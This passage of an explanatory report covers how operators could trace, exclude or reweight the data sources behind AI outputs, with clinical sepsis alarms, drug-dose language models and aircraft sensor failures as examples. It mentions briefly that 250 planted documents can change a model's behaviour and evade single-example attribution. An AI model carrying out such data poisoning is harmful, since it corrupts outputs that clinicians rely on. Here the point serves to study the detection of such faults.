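A method that ranks effects fairly well can still direct investigators to text whose relevance is unclear. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences that teach a model a fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one model on all their text and another without the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact (in this example, Warsaw and Poland). For facts that only the first model learned, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned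 both halves. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the highest figure was 26%.

The other sentences may also have influenced the model. For one method, 66% of the top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one half of the fact, which can still help a model guess. Removing the sentences with both halves, along with some that mentioned only a rarer half, lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on the facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model must therefore have learned many answers less directly. An investigator looking for the page that led a model to give a wrong dose may find that no single page was responsible.

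### The argument that training destroys attribution

OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that wants data owners to control how AI uses their data, argues that these methods attempt something impossible. OpenMined's *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* notes that 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both make 7, so a person who sees only the 7 can't tell which numbers were added. Training adds together the gradients of many examples, and the paper concludes that influence functions are meant to recover information that addition has already destroyed. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* also claims that current systems "mathematically delete information linking source and prediction".

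This is correct for anyone who has only the finished model. Different training data can produce the same parameters, so the parameters alone don't show which data the developer used. Most hospitals that buy a language model are in this position. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution for such models "largely unsolved" and notes that commercial services don't disclose their training data.

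A developer who kept the training data knows that the numbers were 1 and 6, not just their total, so she can subtract the 6 and get 1. Attribution is easiest with addition, because each number contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Training is harder because what a model learns from Hospital E depends on what it has already learned from the other four hospitals, so there may be no fixed amount to subtract. Better records don't solve this problem, which also arose with the two gas detectors.

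OpenMined also argues that tracing every path from training examples to an output is infeasible, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of training steps. MAGIC avoids this problem by working backwards and combining all the paths through each step into a running total, much as ordinary training does when it calculates a gradient. Its correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 show that training had not destroyed the information for someone who still had the data and could replay the run.

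Those results show that good approximate estimates are possible for small removals from fairly small models. They aren't exact recovery, and they don't give data owners the power to withdraw their data. That power is OpenMined's main concern and its reason for favouring models that keep sources separate. The argument gives a buyer good reason to require the supplier to keep the training data, the order in which it was used, the random settings and enough saved states to replay the run. If the supplier deletes these records, OpenMined's objection becomes true of that model.

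### What could help during a shift

MAGIC would be too slow for a nurse with ten minutes, because one replay would take 18 to 30 hours for a model that takes six hours to train. TRAK could respond faster because it can prepare its training gradients in advance, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that the correlations of existing methods were often below 0.4. Even a perfect list of the ten most influential past patients would be of little use to a nurse who can't open or judge their records. The list would be more useful to someone investigating a missed case over several days.

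Scores for single examples can also miss a fault that appears many times. If 250 planted documents change a model's behaviour, removing any one of them leaves 249, which are probably still enough. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one reason attribution methods perform worse. A score for a whole source avoids this problem if that source contains all the faulty records.

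For a small model like the ward alarm, developers can measure each hospital's influence by training five extra versions, each without one hospital's data, and keeping them. The system can then run a patient's data through all six versions in under a second and show "34 with all hospitals, 45 without Hospital E". This also works for models made of decision trees, such as Epic's second sepsis model, where the influence formula fails because the outputs change in jumps. To reduce the effect of chance, the developers should train each version several times and average the scores.

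The difference between 34 and 45 still doesn't show which score is better. Leaving out Hospital E also discards any useful information in its 40,000 records. Someone has to find out how the hospital recorded sepsis, which is much easier for a buyer before installation than for a nurse at night. The buyer could run a year of local patient records through every version and count how often leaving out one hospital would have changed whether the phone rang. If two hospitals recorded sepsis in the same misleading way, removing only one might change little, so the buyer should also test versions without both.

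A simpler approach is to warn the operator that a patient is unlike the people in the training data. For Melissa Beebe's patient, the warning might have read "Only 12 of 200,000 training patients had leukaemia". The system only has to count similar patients, which takes almost no time, and the nurse can respond by relying less on the score and examining the patient. The warning would not help the woman with early sepsis, because she resembles thousands of training patients and the fault is in what Hospital E recorded about them. It would also miss corrupted text about a common drug, since questions about that drug would closely resemble the training data.

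| Information | When someone could use it | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of single examples | In an investigation lasting hours or days | One mistyped record | The same error in hundreds of records |
| Scores from versions that each omit one hospital | During a shift, if the model is small and the versions are ready | One hospital's misleading way of recording sepsis | The same habit at two hospitals |
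| Warning that the patient is unlike the training population | During a shift | Too few similar patients in training | Wrong diagnoses recorded for similar patients |

Training extra versions of a large language model would cost far too much, and a hospital usually can't see the training data anyway. But staff could still test what the model learned in training by asking it, say, 100 questions about doses without giving it any documents, then comparing its answers with the hospital's current guideline. This would give pharmacists a list of drugs for which the model's answers conflict with the guideline, though it wouldn't show where a wrong dose came from.

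## Letting operators exclude or reweight a source

Pharmacists who discover that a language model learned an outdated gentamicin dose need to keep that dose from determining the next order. The nurse with the loose electrode needs a score that excludes the electrode's signal. Rerunning a small model is enough for the nurse, but the pharmacists may need a model that developers built from the start to allow such exclusions.

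The table lists five kinds of control, from the shallowest change to the deepest. The delays are rough estimates for controls that someone has already built and tested.

| Control | What the operator does | What the system computes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without a source | Marks the respiratory rate as unusable | A new score from the remaining data | Under a second |
| Filter documents | Limits the search to guidelines now in force | A new search and a new answer | Seconds |
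| Change a weight | Turns down a satellite position | The same formula with a different weight | Under a second |
| Steer between documents and memory | Chooses "follow the hospital's documents" | A new answer that leans further towards the documents | Seconds, up to about twice the usual time |
| Switch off part of a model | Deselects a body of training data | A new answer from the remaining parts | Seconds, if developers trained the parts separately |

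### Rerunning the ward alarm without the respiratory rate

As in ablation, the software has to give the model a replacement for any reading the nurse removes, because a model trained only on complete records responds unpredictably to a gap. Suppose the software sends a zero. The ward alarm adds no points for rates of 18 or below, so the man's score falls from 62 to 31, which happens to be correct. But another patient with the same other data and a loose electrode might really be breathing 30 times a minute. Her score would also fall to 31, and the phone would not sound an alert.

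Developers can avoid this by training the model with inputs missing. They take complete past records, blank out the respiratory rate in a random share of them and mark the gaps, but leave the diagnoses unchanged. The model then learns what the other data imply when the rate is unknown. In effect, it averages over the rates that similar patients had:

score without the rate = sum of (share of similar patients with each rate × score at that rate)

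Suppose that 40% of past patients with data like this man's had a rate of 18 or less, 30% had a rate of 23 and 30% had a rate of 27. Their scores would be 31, 46.5 and 58.9:

0.40 × 31 + 0.30 × 46.5 + 0.30 × 58.9 ≈ 44

When the operator can measure a source again, a button for entering a fresh value is more useful than one for excluding the old value. Suppose a false reading of fast breathing has helped raise a patient's score to 62, above the warning threshold of 40. If the nurse excludes respiratory rate, the score drops only to 44 and the warning stays on, because the system still has no evidence that he is breathing normally. If she instead counts 18 breaths a minute and enters that number, the score drops to 31 and the warning turns off.

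The gaps in the training records have to be random. In everyday records they often aren't, because staff may skip a measurement in patients who look well. A model trained on those records could treat a missing rate as a sign of health and give the man a 25. Developers should also blank out several inputs at once, since a nurse who distrusts an electrode may want to exclude everything it measures. The system also has to exclude any copy of the reading, such as one in the nursing notes.

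### Filtering the documents

OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* describes software that sends a user's question only to the sources the user picks, such as three news outlets. A hospital could let a doctor limit a search in the same way, to the hospital's own guidelines or to documents from the past two years. The system would then search again and write a new answer.

A date filter can let through an old edition, because the date on a file may be when someone uploaded it. A two-year limit would also exclude a sound guideline that nobody has needed to revise for three years. Filtering by status, such as "in force" or "withdrawn", works better if somebody keeps the status up to date.

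A worse failure occurs when the filter removes every relevant passage. The model can still write a fluent answer from what it learned in training, which may include the edition the doctor excluded. The software should report that no relevant passage passed the filter and leave the dose blank.

### Changing the weights in a formula

When a system combines its sources with an explicit formula, an operator can change a weight directly. On the ship whose blended position gives 99.75% of the weight to a satellite fix and the rest to a radio fix, an officer who distrusts the satellites might cut their weight to 50%. If the satellite fix is 31 km out, the blend is still 15.5 km out. To bring the error below 500 metres, he would have to cut the weight to about 1.6%. Reducing a source's weight makes sense when it is noisier than usual, but a broken source needs a weight of zero. The display must also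 recalculate its stated error, which rises from about 10 metres to 200 once only the radio fix remains.

For a yes-or-no question, the weight can act as a power on each source's likelihood ratio (LR):

odds = starting odds × LR₁^a₁ × LR₂^a₂ × …

A weight of 1 counts the evidence in full, and a weight of 0 ignores it. In the earlier sepsis example, an antibiotic order with a ratio of 5 raised the probability from 57% to 87%, but this counted the nursing notes twice. A weight of 0.25 reduces the ratio to about 1.5 and the probability to 67%, while a weight of 0.5 gives a probability of 75%.

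A nurse at the bedside can't tell whether an order should get a weight of 0.25 or 0.5, so she can't use a slider's precision. A slider also has hundreds of settings that nobody has tested. With only three settings, such as "count fully", "count a little" and "ignore", the hospital could test each one on old records before nurses use it.

### Steering a language model between its documents and its memory

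A language model has no formula with a weight for "the guideline". Context-aware decoding, a method from 2023, gets a similar effect from outside the model. For each token, the software runs the model with the documents and again without them, then favours tokens that the documents made more likely:

p(token) ∝ p(token with documents)^(1 + α) ÷ p(token without documents)^α

Suppose the only two options are 240 mg, which the corrected guideline implies, and 400 mg, which the model learned in training. The model assigns 240 mg a probability of 40% with the guideline in its context and 5% without it.

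| Setting of α | Probability of 240 mg | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | Memory alone |
| 0 | 40% | Ordinary use |
| 0.5 | 70% | Leans towards the documents |
| 1 | 89% | Leans further |

The method takes about twice the computation and needs access to the model's token probabilities. It also treats all the documents as one source, so it can't favour the guideline over an old handout. And it amplifies whatever the documents contain, so if someone has typed 50 mg per kg instead of 5, a higher α makes the model more likely to copy the mistake.

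Minder, Du and colleagues looked for a control inside the model in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and asked where Paris is. Each prompt also told the model whether to follow or ignore the statement. A pair of prompts counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 got 85% to 95% of pairs right.

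The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal state from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, to find out which layers the choice depended on. In each model they found a single direction in a single layer that encodes whether the model follows the text or its memory. Changing the value along that direction switches which one the model follows and should add almost no delay. They found the direction in fine-tuned models, but it also worked in the untuned models of the same family, even when the prompt contained no instruction.

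This is promising for a supplier with access to the model's internals. But the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, the questions were about simple facts, and an error rate of 5% to 15% would be far too high for questions about doses. The right setting can also change within one conversation. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to summarise an opinion article and then to criticise it. A doctor may likewise ask what the guideline recommends, then whether the recommendation looks wrong. If the model can use only the guideline, it has little basis for answering the second question.

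### Attribution-based control

All these controls leave the training data in place. OpenMined wants people to also be able to switch off what a model learned from a particular source, a goal it calls attribution-based control. People who use AI would choose which sources they rely on for each prediction, and data owners would choose which predictions to support, and by how much. A hospital could then let its records inform sepsis scores but not insurance decisions.

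The proposed architecture divides a model into a dense section and a set of sparse sections, one for each source. OpenMined reasons that some patterns, such as grammar and logic, appear in nearly every source and belong to nobody, so they can go into the dense section, where training mixes everything together. Specific facts, such as a company's manufacturing process, usually come from few sources, so they go into the sparse sections, which the model uses only when it needs them.

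OpenMined would decide what goes where by adapting differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any one contributor's data can affect a result. Information that many sources share would go into the dense section, and the rest would stay with its source. The model would fetch that remaining data over a network when a user asks a question, so owners wouldn't have to hand over a copy. Cryptographic methods would keep the data private and let users verify where it came from.

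OpenMined lists three hypotheses that researchers still have to test:

- privacy filters can separate common information from information specific to one source;
- developers can divide the sparse part further, so that each source controls its own section;
- sections from different sources can work together efficiently.

If the second hypothesis fails, a hospital that withdraws its records may leave some of their influence in another hospital's section. If the third fails, users will be able to exclude or reweight sources cleanly, but the model will perform poorly.

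OpenMined cites accuracy figures for existing methods that keep sources apart or limit their influence. Most come from tests on MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits. The loss of accuracy is easier to see as an increase in errors.

| Method | Accuracy without the restriction | Accuracy with it | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy in an ordinary network | 98.3% | 90% | 1.7% to 10% |
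| Separate training on dissimilar data sets, then averaging | 98.69% | 96.29% | 1.3% to 3.7% |
| PATE, which combines the votes of separately trained models | 99.2% | 98.5% | 0.8% to 1.5% |

Even the best of these nearly doubles the errors. In response, OpenMined cites RETRO, a language model that looks up text in an external database and matched GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. That is good evidence that developers can move much of a model's knowledge outside it. It doesn't show that an operator can remove one source cleanly, and results on handwritten digits don't show how much the separation would increase errors in a hospital.

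### Models with removable parts

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several parallel networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. An operator can't exclude cardiology data by switching off a "cardiology expert", because developers train all the experts together on all the data.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed the most heavily used experts from one layer at a time in the model OLMoE. Removing seven of the eight active experts lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 8% on average in the early and middle layers tested, and by about 35% in the last layer. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed single experts that the model had chosen for a particular subject, such as religion, and found no reliable loss specific to that subject, possibly because other experts compensated. Such redundancy makes a model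 robust, but it also means that operators can't remove a source by removing an expert.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) kept data sources separate during training. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public web text, then trained seven more experts, each on one collection of data, such as news, code or academic papers. They trained each new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public model, so that every expert learned to work with the same model. Each expert also has its own entry in the router, so an operator can exclude a collection by deleting its expert and that entry, without retraining.

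When the researchers removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. They also compared a smaller version, with four collections, against models without this separation.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public data only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, with experts that never trained alongside the public model | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 46.7 |
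| FlexOlmo, with extra tuning of the router | 47.8 |
| One mixture trained on everything, with the same computation and half the data | 46.3 |
| One mixture trained on everything, with twice the computation and the same data | 51.5 |

Making sources removable therefore lowered the score by about four points compared with a model that learned from the same data without restrictions. That is a much better trade-off than one would expect from the MNIST figures, though each answer also takes more computation than one from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

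Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data, but this guarantee applies more to documents than to the facts in them. If the same antibiotic dose appears on public websites, the public expert will still have been trained on it after the hospital's expert is removed. The seven collections were also partly simulated. A classifier picked the news articles out of a general web crawl, and any it missed stayed in the public part.

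The design helps users more than data owners. Anyone who has a copy of the model can put a removed expert back. With the mathematics expert switched on, the researchers recovered 0.7% of its training documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them. An owner who wants to veto particular predictions would have to keep the expert on its own computers, as OpenMined proposes.

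Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended FlexOlmo's approach to the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and reason. Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, hurt performance badly at these stages, so they let each expert's training change the shared layers and then averaged the results. Their model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything, and they could add or upgrade one expert without retraining the rest. But this method weakens the guarantee, because data that changed the shared layers will leave traces there after its expert is removed.

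*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) runs into the same difficulty when it removes experts from a merged model. It recommends keeping the full average of the shared parameters only where perfect removal isn't necessary. A buyer should therefore ask which parameters each source changed, because switching off an expert may leave its source's influence in the shared parameters.

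Two other results suggest that developers can make removal precise if they train for it. *EMO* (2026) reports that ordinary mixture-of-experts models lose more than 10% of their performance when they keep only a quarter of their experts, while a model pretrained to be modular loses much less. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can delete. Across six comparisons after fine-tuning, deleting these experts cut scores in the target field by 11 to 39 points and other scores by no more than 3.4 points. In one case, however, the target score was still 42.8% after deletion, down from 81.7%, so the model may have kept much of the knowledge.

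Both of those models separate knowledge by subject. A hospital that wants to exclude Hospital E's data needs a model that separates knowledge by source, and FlexOlmo comes closest to doing that. For a small model such as the ward alarm, switching to the version trained without Hospital E is simpler and makes it clear exactly what has been removed.

### When software does the excluding

Sometimes operators don't have time to exclude a source by hand. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, one faulty sensor had reported too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A program called MCAS then moved the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with their trim switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released it.

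The pilots had a crude form of source control, since two cutout switches would have disabled MCAS. But the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), concluded that the crews could not effectively manage the stabiliser and the fault's many other effects at once. It therefore required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure.

The original software used one sensor. The revised version receives both and has three responses.

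| What the computers detect | What MCAS does |
|---|---|
| Two valid readings within 5.5 degrees of each other | Keeps working |
| Two apparently valid readings more than 5.5 degrees apart for a set time | Shuts down for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light |
| An electrical fault in one sensor's circuit | Drops that sensor and keeps working with the other |

When two readings disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong, so it stops. When it detects an electrical fault in one sensor, it drops that sensor, leaving MCAS with a single reading and nothing to compare it with. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could move the stabiliser only once, by at most 2.5 degrees.

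Shutting MCAS off is a good response here because pilots can manage without it. It is meant to make the control column feel heavier in situations that airliners rarely enter. But a sepsis alarm that shut down whenever two breathing sensors disagreed would leave a patient unmonitored when fast breathing might be a sign of illness.

With three sensors, software can take a vote, which usually lets it keep working after one fails. But the vote can go wrong, as it did on XL Airways flight 888T in November 2008. The crew took off from Perpignan, France, to check the systems of a leased Airbus A320 that the airline was returning to Air New Zealand. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors, according to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010). Water got into two of the three angle-of-attack sensors and froze at altitude.

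BEA, the French accident investigator, reports that sensors 1 and 2 stuck in level flight at about 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. Because the flight was steady when they stuck, their readings were plausible and agreed with each other. If two stuck sensors read 4 degrees and the third correctly reads 15, for example, a majority vote and the middle value both give 4. When the crew later slowed the aircraft to show that its stall protection worked, the two wrong sensors outvoted the right one and the protection did not act. The aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

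The usual argument for voting depends on sensors failing independently. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least two of three fail is about 3 in a million. But if one rinse in 10,000 lets water into two sensors, the chance after a rinse is about 100 in a million, over 30 times as high. The 5.5-degree test on the 737 would also not detect two sensors stuck at the same angle. A better test would check whether each sensor moves when the aircraft's speed and attitude change.

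The crew did no better than the software. They didn't know that ice had blocked the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and they made the low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) distinguishes between checking the protections, when a crew prepares for them to fail, and demonstrating them, when it expects them to work. A button to exclude sensors 1 and 2 would have helped only if somebody had already suspected those sensors were faulty.

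### Who should hold the control

The best argument for giving operators control is that they may know things that aren't in the data, such as that an electrode is loose or a building has become a school. An automatic rule works only from its inputs and may discard the one reading that matters. If the ward alarm rejected any result that clashed with a patient's other data, it might discard the lactate of 4.2 that is the first sign of sepsis in someone who otherwise looks well.

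But operators who can exclude any source may keep excluding sources until they get the answer they want. With four sources, the ward alarm can produce 15 different scores for one patient. A tired nurse who wants fewer alerts could probably find a score below 40, and an officer under pressure to supply targets could find a reason to doubt the report that would rule one out. Neither has to be dishonest to do this, because people look harder for faults in inconvenient evidence.

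Three rules make this harder. The operator must choose the source and give a reason before the new score appears. The original score stays on the screen beside the new one. The log keeps both, so the hospital can notice if one ward excludes the respiratory rate ten times as often as another.

The permission needed to exclude a source should depend on how the exclusion affects the decision. The dangerous exclusions are those that silence an alarm on the ward or keep a site on a target list. The table shows one possible way to set these permissions for the ward alarm.

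| Change | Who may make it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a reading with a fresh measurement | The nurse | The log keeps the old value |
| Exclude a source when the alarm stays on, or starts | The nurse | A reason in the log |
| Exclude a source when the alarm goes quiet | The nurse, after examining the patient | A second nurse or a doctor confirms within 15 minutes |
| Change a source's weight for every patient | The hospital's clinical safety team | A test on old records |
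| Remove a source from training | The supplier, with the hospital's agreement | A new validation |

A second-person check can discourage people from overriding an alarm. Melissa Beebe, the oncology nurse, drew her patient's blood because overriding the alert required a physician's approval. If the check takes longer than obeying the alarm, people will obey it. The second person also needs the time and freedom to refuse, which the senior officers responsible for approving flagged sites before the Minab strike may have lacked.

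Giving data owners this control is harder. OpenMined's proposal would let them enforce their preferences while a user waits, with a person reviewing the request if necessary. That wait may suit a journalist querying a news archive, but not a nurse who has ten minutes. If a hospital withdrew its data at 03:00, scores would also change on every ward that relied on those data. Owners of medical data can have good reasons to withdraw them, such as a patient refusing consent. For life-critical uses, a contract could delay the withdrawal until the next tested release of the model, unless the data themselves are dangerous.

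Every exclusion should also expire. The 737 keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight, which is reasonable because flights are short and nobody can repair a sensor in the air. But a patient may stay in the hospital for two weeks, and if the nurse's exclusion is still on after someone reattaches the loose electrode, the alarm will miss a real rise in his breathing rate. The exclusion should end at that point, or after an hour unless the nurse renews it.

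When neither the software nor the operator can tell what a source should have contributed, the system can abstain by withholding the score and showing the reason. It should try the lowest and highest plausible values and abstain only if they lead to different actions, because abstaining every time an input fails would be excessive. In the ward alarm, for example, the respiratory rate can add anything from 0 to 31 points, so the system would test both 0 and 31.

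| Score from the other data | Possible range | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 36 | Stays silent |
| 31 | 31 to 62 | Withholds the score and asks the nurse to count breaths |
| 65 | 65 to 96 | Rings |

This would have worked for the man at 03:15 if the monitor had detected the fault. The nurse would have received a request to count his breaths for a minute, and would not have had a score of 62 to dispute. If 2% of readings are faulty, a ward with 30 patients has on average fewer than one faulty reading at a time, so she could keep up with the requests. At 20% she would have six at a time, which is too many to check by hand, and the hospital should buy better electrodes.

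## Showing source influence to operators

A nurse asked to count a patient's breaths knows what to do next. If she instead receives a score and a list of the sources behind it, she has to work out what the list means for her patient, and she may decide no better than she would with the score alone. Experiments on similar displays have had mixed results. Most tested something other than source influence, such as the system's confidence or a set of citations, so their results apply to source displays only by analogy.

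### Displays that improved decisions

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they call for different responses. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied 30 instructor pilots who had a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence change as they flew. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

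This is good evidence, because the pilots were professionals and the experimenters counted stalls instead of asking for opinions. But the display didn't show source influence. Cancro and colleagues interpret "confidence" in this experiment as how closely the current case matched the aid's training data. On that reading, it resembles a warning that few of the ward alarm's training patients had leukaemia. A pilot who sees the figure drop knows to be careful, but can't tell from it which sensor to doubt.

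Soldiers face a related problem with devices that identify friendly troops by their transponders. If a device gets no reply, it can show only "unknown", because the target may be an enemy or a friend whose transponder has failed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use such an aid in a simulation. They varied the aid's reliability and told half of the participants what it was. As the reliability changed, those participants were better at adjusting how readily they treated a target as hostile.

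The form of the information also matters. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence project that included three experiments on reliability and trust. In the third, participants told targets apart better when the display showed reliability as a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display integrated this information rather than showing it separately. For the ward alarm, this suggests putting the age of a lactate result beside the result, not on a separate page about data quality.

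*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two experiments that come closer to displaying data sources. In each, 90 people recruited online decided whether to land a simulated Mars probe on a trajectory that an AI had proposed. Some first saw three screens showing the conditions the AI also used: the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the required entry angle. Others went straight to the trajectory. Everyone made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their mind.

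In the second experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in one kind of weather, which the researchers didn't reveal. People who had seen the conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with wrong advice. Among those who knew most about the conditions, agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, so even they often followed it. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Nobody in the experiment had a time limit.

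The comparison favours the display, because people who skipped the three screens couldn't know about the weather, whereas a nurse can usually look up a lactate result herself. The experiment therefore shows the value of giving people the evidence before the advice, but not whether they would benefit further from learning how much each piece of evidence influenced that advice.

Some participants also had to mark each of six charts about the trajectory as "good", "bad" or "maybe". This didn't significantly improve their decisions, and they tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating. It is better to show people the data that matters than to make them click through the charts.

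### Explanations that changed opinions more than decisions

Intensive-care clinicians have tried a display that shows the influence of sources indirectly, through the influence of variables. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 clinicians to decide treatment for four sepsis patients from real records with the names removed. An AI trained on past cases recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician made one decision without the AI, one with its recommendation in words, one with an added chart of the five most influential variables, and one with a chart comparing alternative treatments.

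On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of variables than with words alone, and said the chart version boosted their confidence by 1.08 points more. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version. They made the same choice 33% of the time without seeing any recommendation. Each percentage covers 24 decisions, so the difference is only two decisions.

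This result doesn't show that the chart failed to improve treatment. Nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, and the researchers deliberately picked cases in which the AI's recommendations differed from common practice, so following them more often might have been a mistake. Every clinician also saw the four versions in the same order, so the chart's effect can't be separated from the effect of practice at the task. The chart also explained only part of the system, which sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a treatment for each. The chart showed which variables had placed the patient in a group, but not why the AI recommended that group's treatment.

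The clinicians' spoken comments are more informative than the percentages. One senior doctor had assumed that the AI was relying on the pressure in a large vein, then saw from the chart that it was using blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. The doctor spent extra mental effort guessing where the recommendation came from. Another couldn't see why a low urea result should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Both learned something about the AI's sources, but neither could find out whether the AI was wrong or had detected something they had missed.

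Twelve of the 24 clinicians accepted one drug and refused the other, changed a dose, or put off part of the treatment until they had seen how the patient responded. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation, and a simple count of agreement misses it. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three followed it completely or not at all depending on how sure they were, and two accepted some part of every recommendation. Seniority didn't explain the pattern, since the two most trusting clinicians were both senior doctors.

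A larger experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, did use cases with right answers. In it, 457 American hospital clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers made some of the AI models systematically biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Predictions from these models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

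Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With these explanations, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, about two points less than without them. That improvement could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations showed influence within one source, the X-ray, and it takes some skill to infer from a highlighted patch that a model is responding to a patient's age. A sentence such as "this diagnosis depends on the patient being over 80" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test one.

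*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that operators will study such displays more carefully when lives depend on them. In the experiment, 52 people recruited online diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-drawn creatures, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For one group, the disease was mild. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and its members could lose a larger bonus by making mistakes.

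The high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each decision and followed wrong advice more often, with a small-to-medium effect (r = 0.27). But the groups didn't differ significantly on the measures designed to isolate appropriate reliance. For example, when a person's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes (p = 0.054).

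Thinking longer seemed to help only the low-stakes group. In that group, a decision that took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, the odds ratio was 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.99, or essentially no difference. Harder images may also take longer, so this doesn't prove that thinking stopped helping under pressure. The screens showed only the AI's advice, so the study didn't test whether a warning about a bad source would have changed the result.

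### Citations that nobody opens

Language models usually display sources as a list of links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links in a 2025 experiment with 308 people who used a model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

That is a good reason to provide sources, but only if somebody reads them. In another 2025 experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Citations can therefore reassure people who never open them.

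A nurse with ten minutes won't open the antibiotic guideline to check a dose of gentamicin. The software could show the sentence containing the dose, with the guideline's date, directly under the AI's advice. She could then see a mismatch without clicking, although she still couldn't tell whether the model had used that sentence or found it afterwards.

### How close the experiments came to source influence

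| Experiment | What people saw | How it differs from source influence |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | The aid's changing confidence | Doesn't identify a source |
| Wang, Jamieson and Hollands | The aid's reliability | Doesn't identify a source |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The conditions the AI used | Doesn't show how much each one counted |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | The five most influential variables | Concerns the patient's group, not the treatment |
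| Jabbour and colleagues | Influential parts of an X-ray | Compares parts of one source |
| Kim and colleagues; Ding and colleagues | Links to sources | A linked source may have had no influence |
| Johnson | Advice alone | Tests the stakes, not a display |

None of these experiments showed operators how an output would change without a named source, revealed that the source was old or faulty, and then measured whether they decided better. The experiments therefore don't prove that a source display works, as a supplier might claim, or that such displays are useless, as a sceptic might conclude from the X-ray experiment.

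### Why accurate displays fail

Reading a source display takes effort, even when the information is good. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians rated cases about one point harder on the seven-point scale when they had the chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. Some of that effort may have been useful, since a few clinicians considered options they would otherwise have missed, but it was wasted for those who ignored the AI anyway. A source display can also take too long, demand too much attention or interrupt established ways of working. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that clinicians often dismiss AI tools for these reasons.

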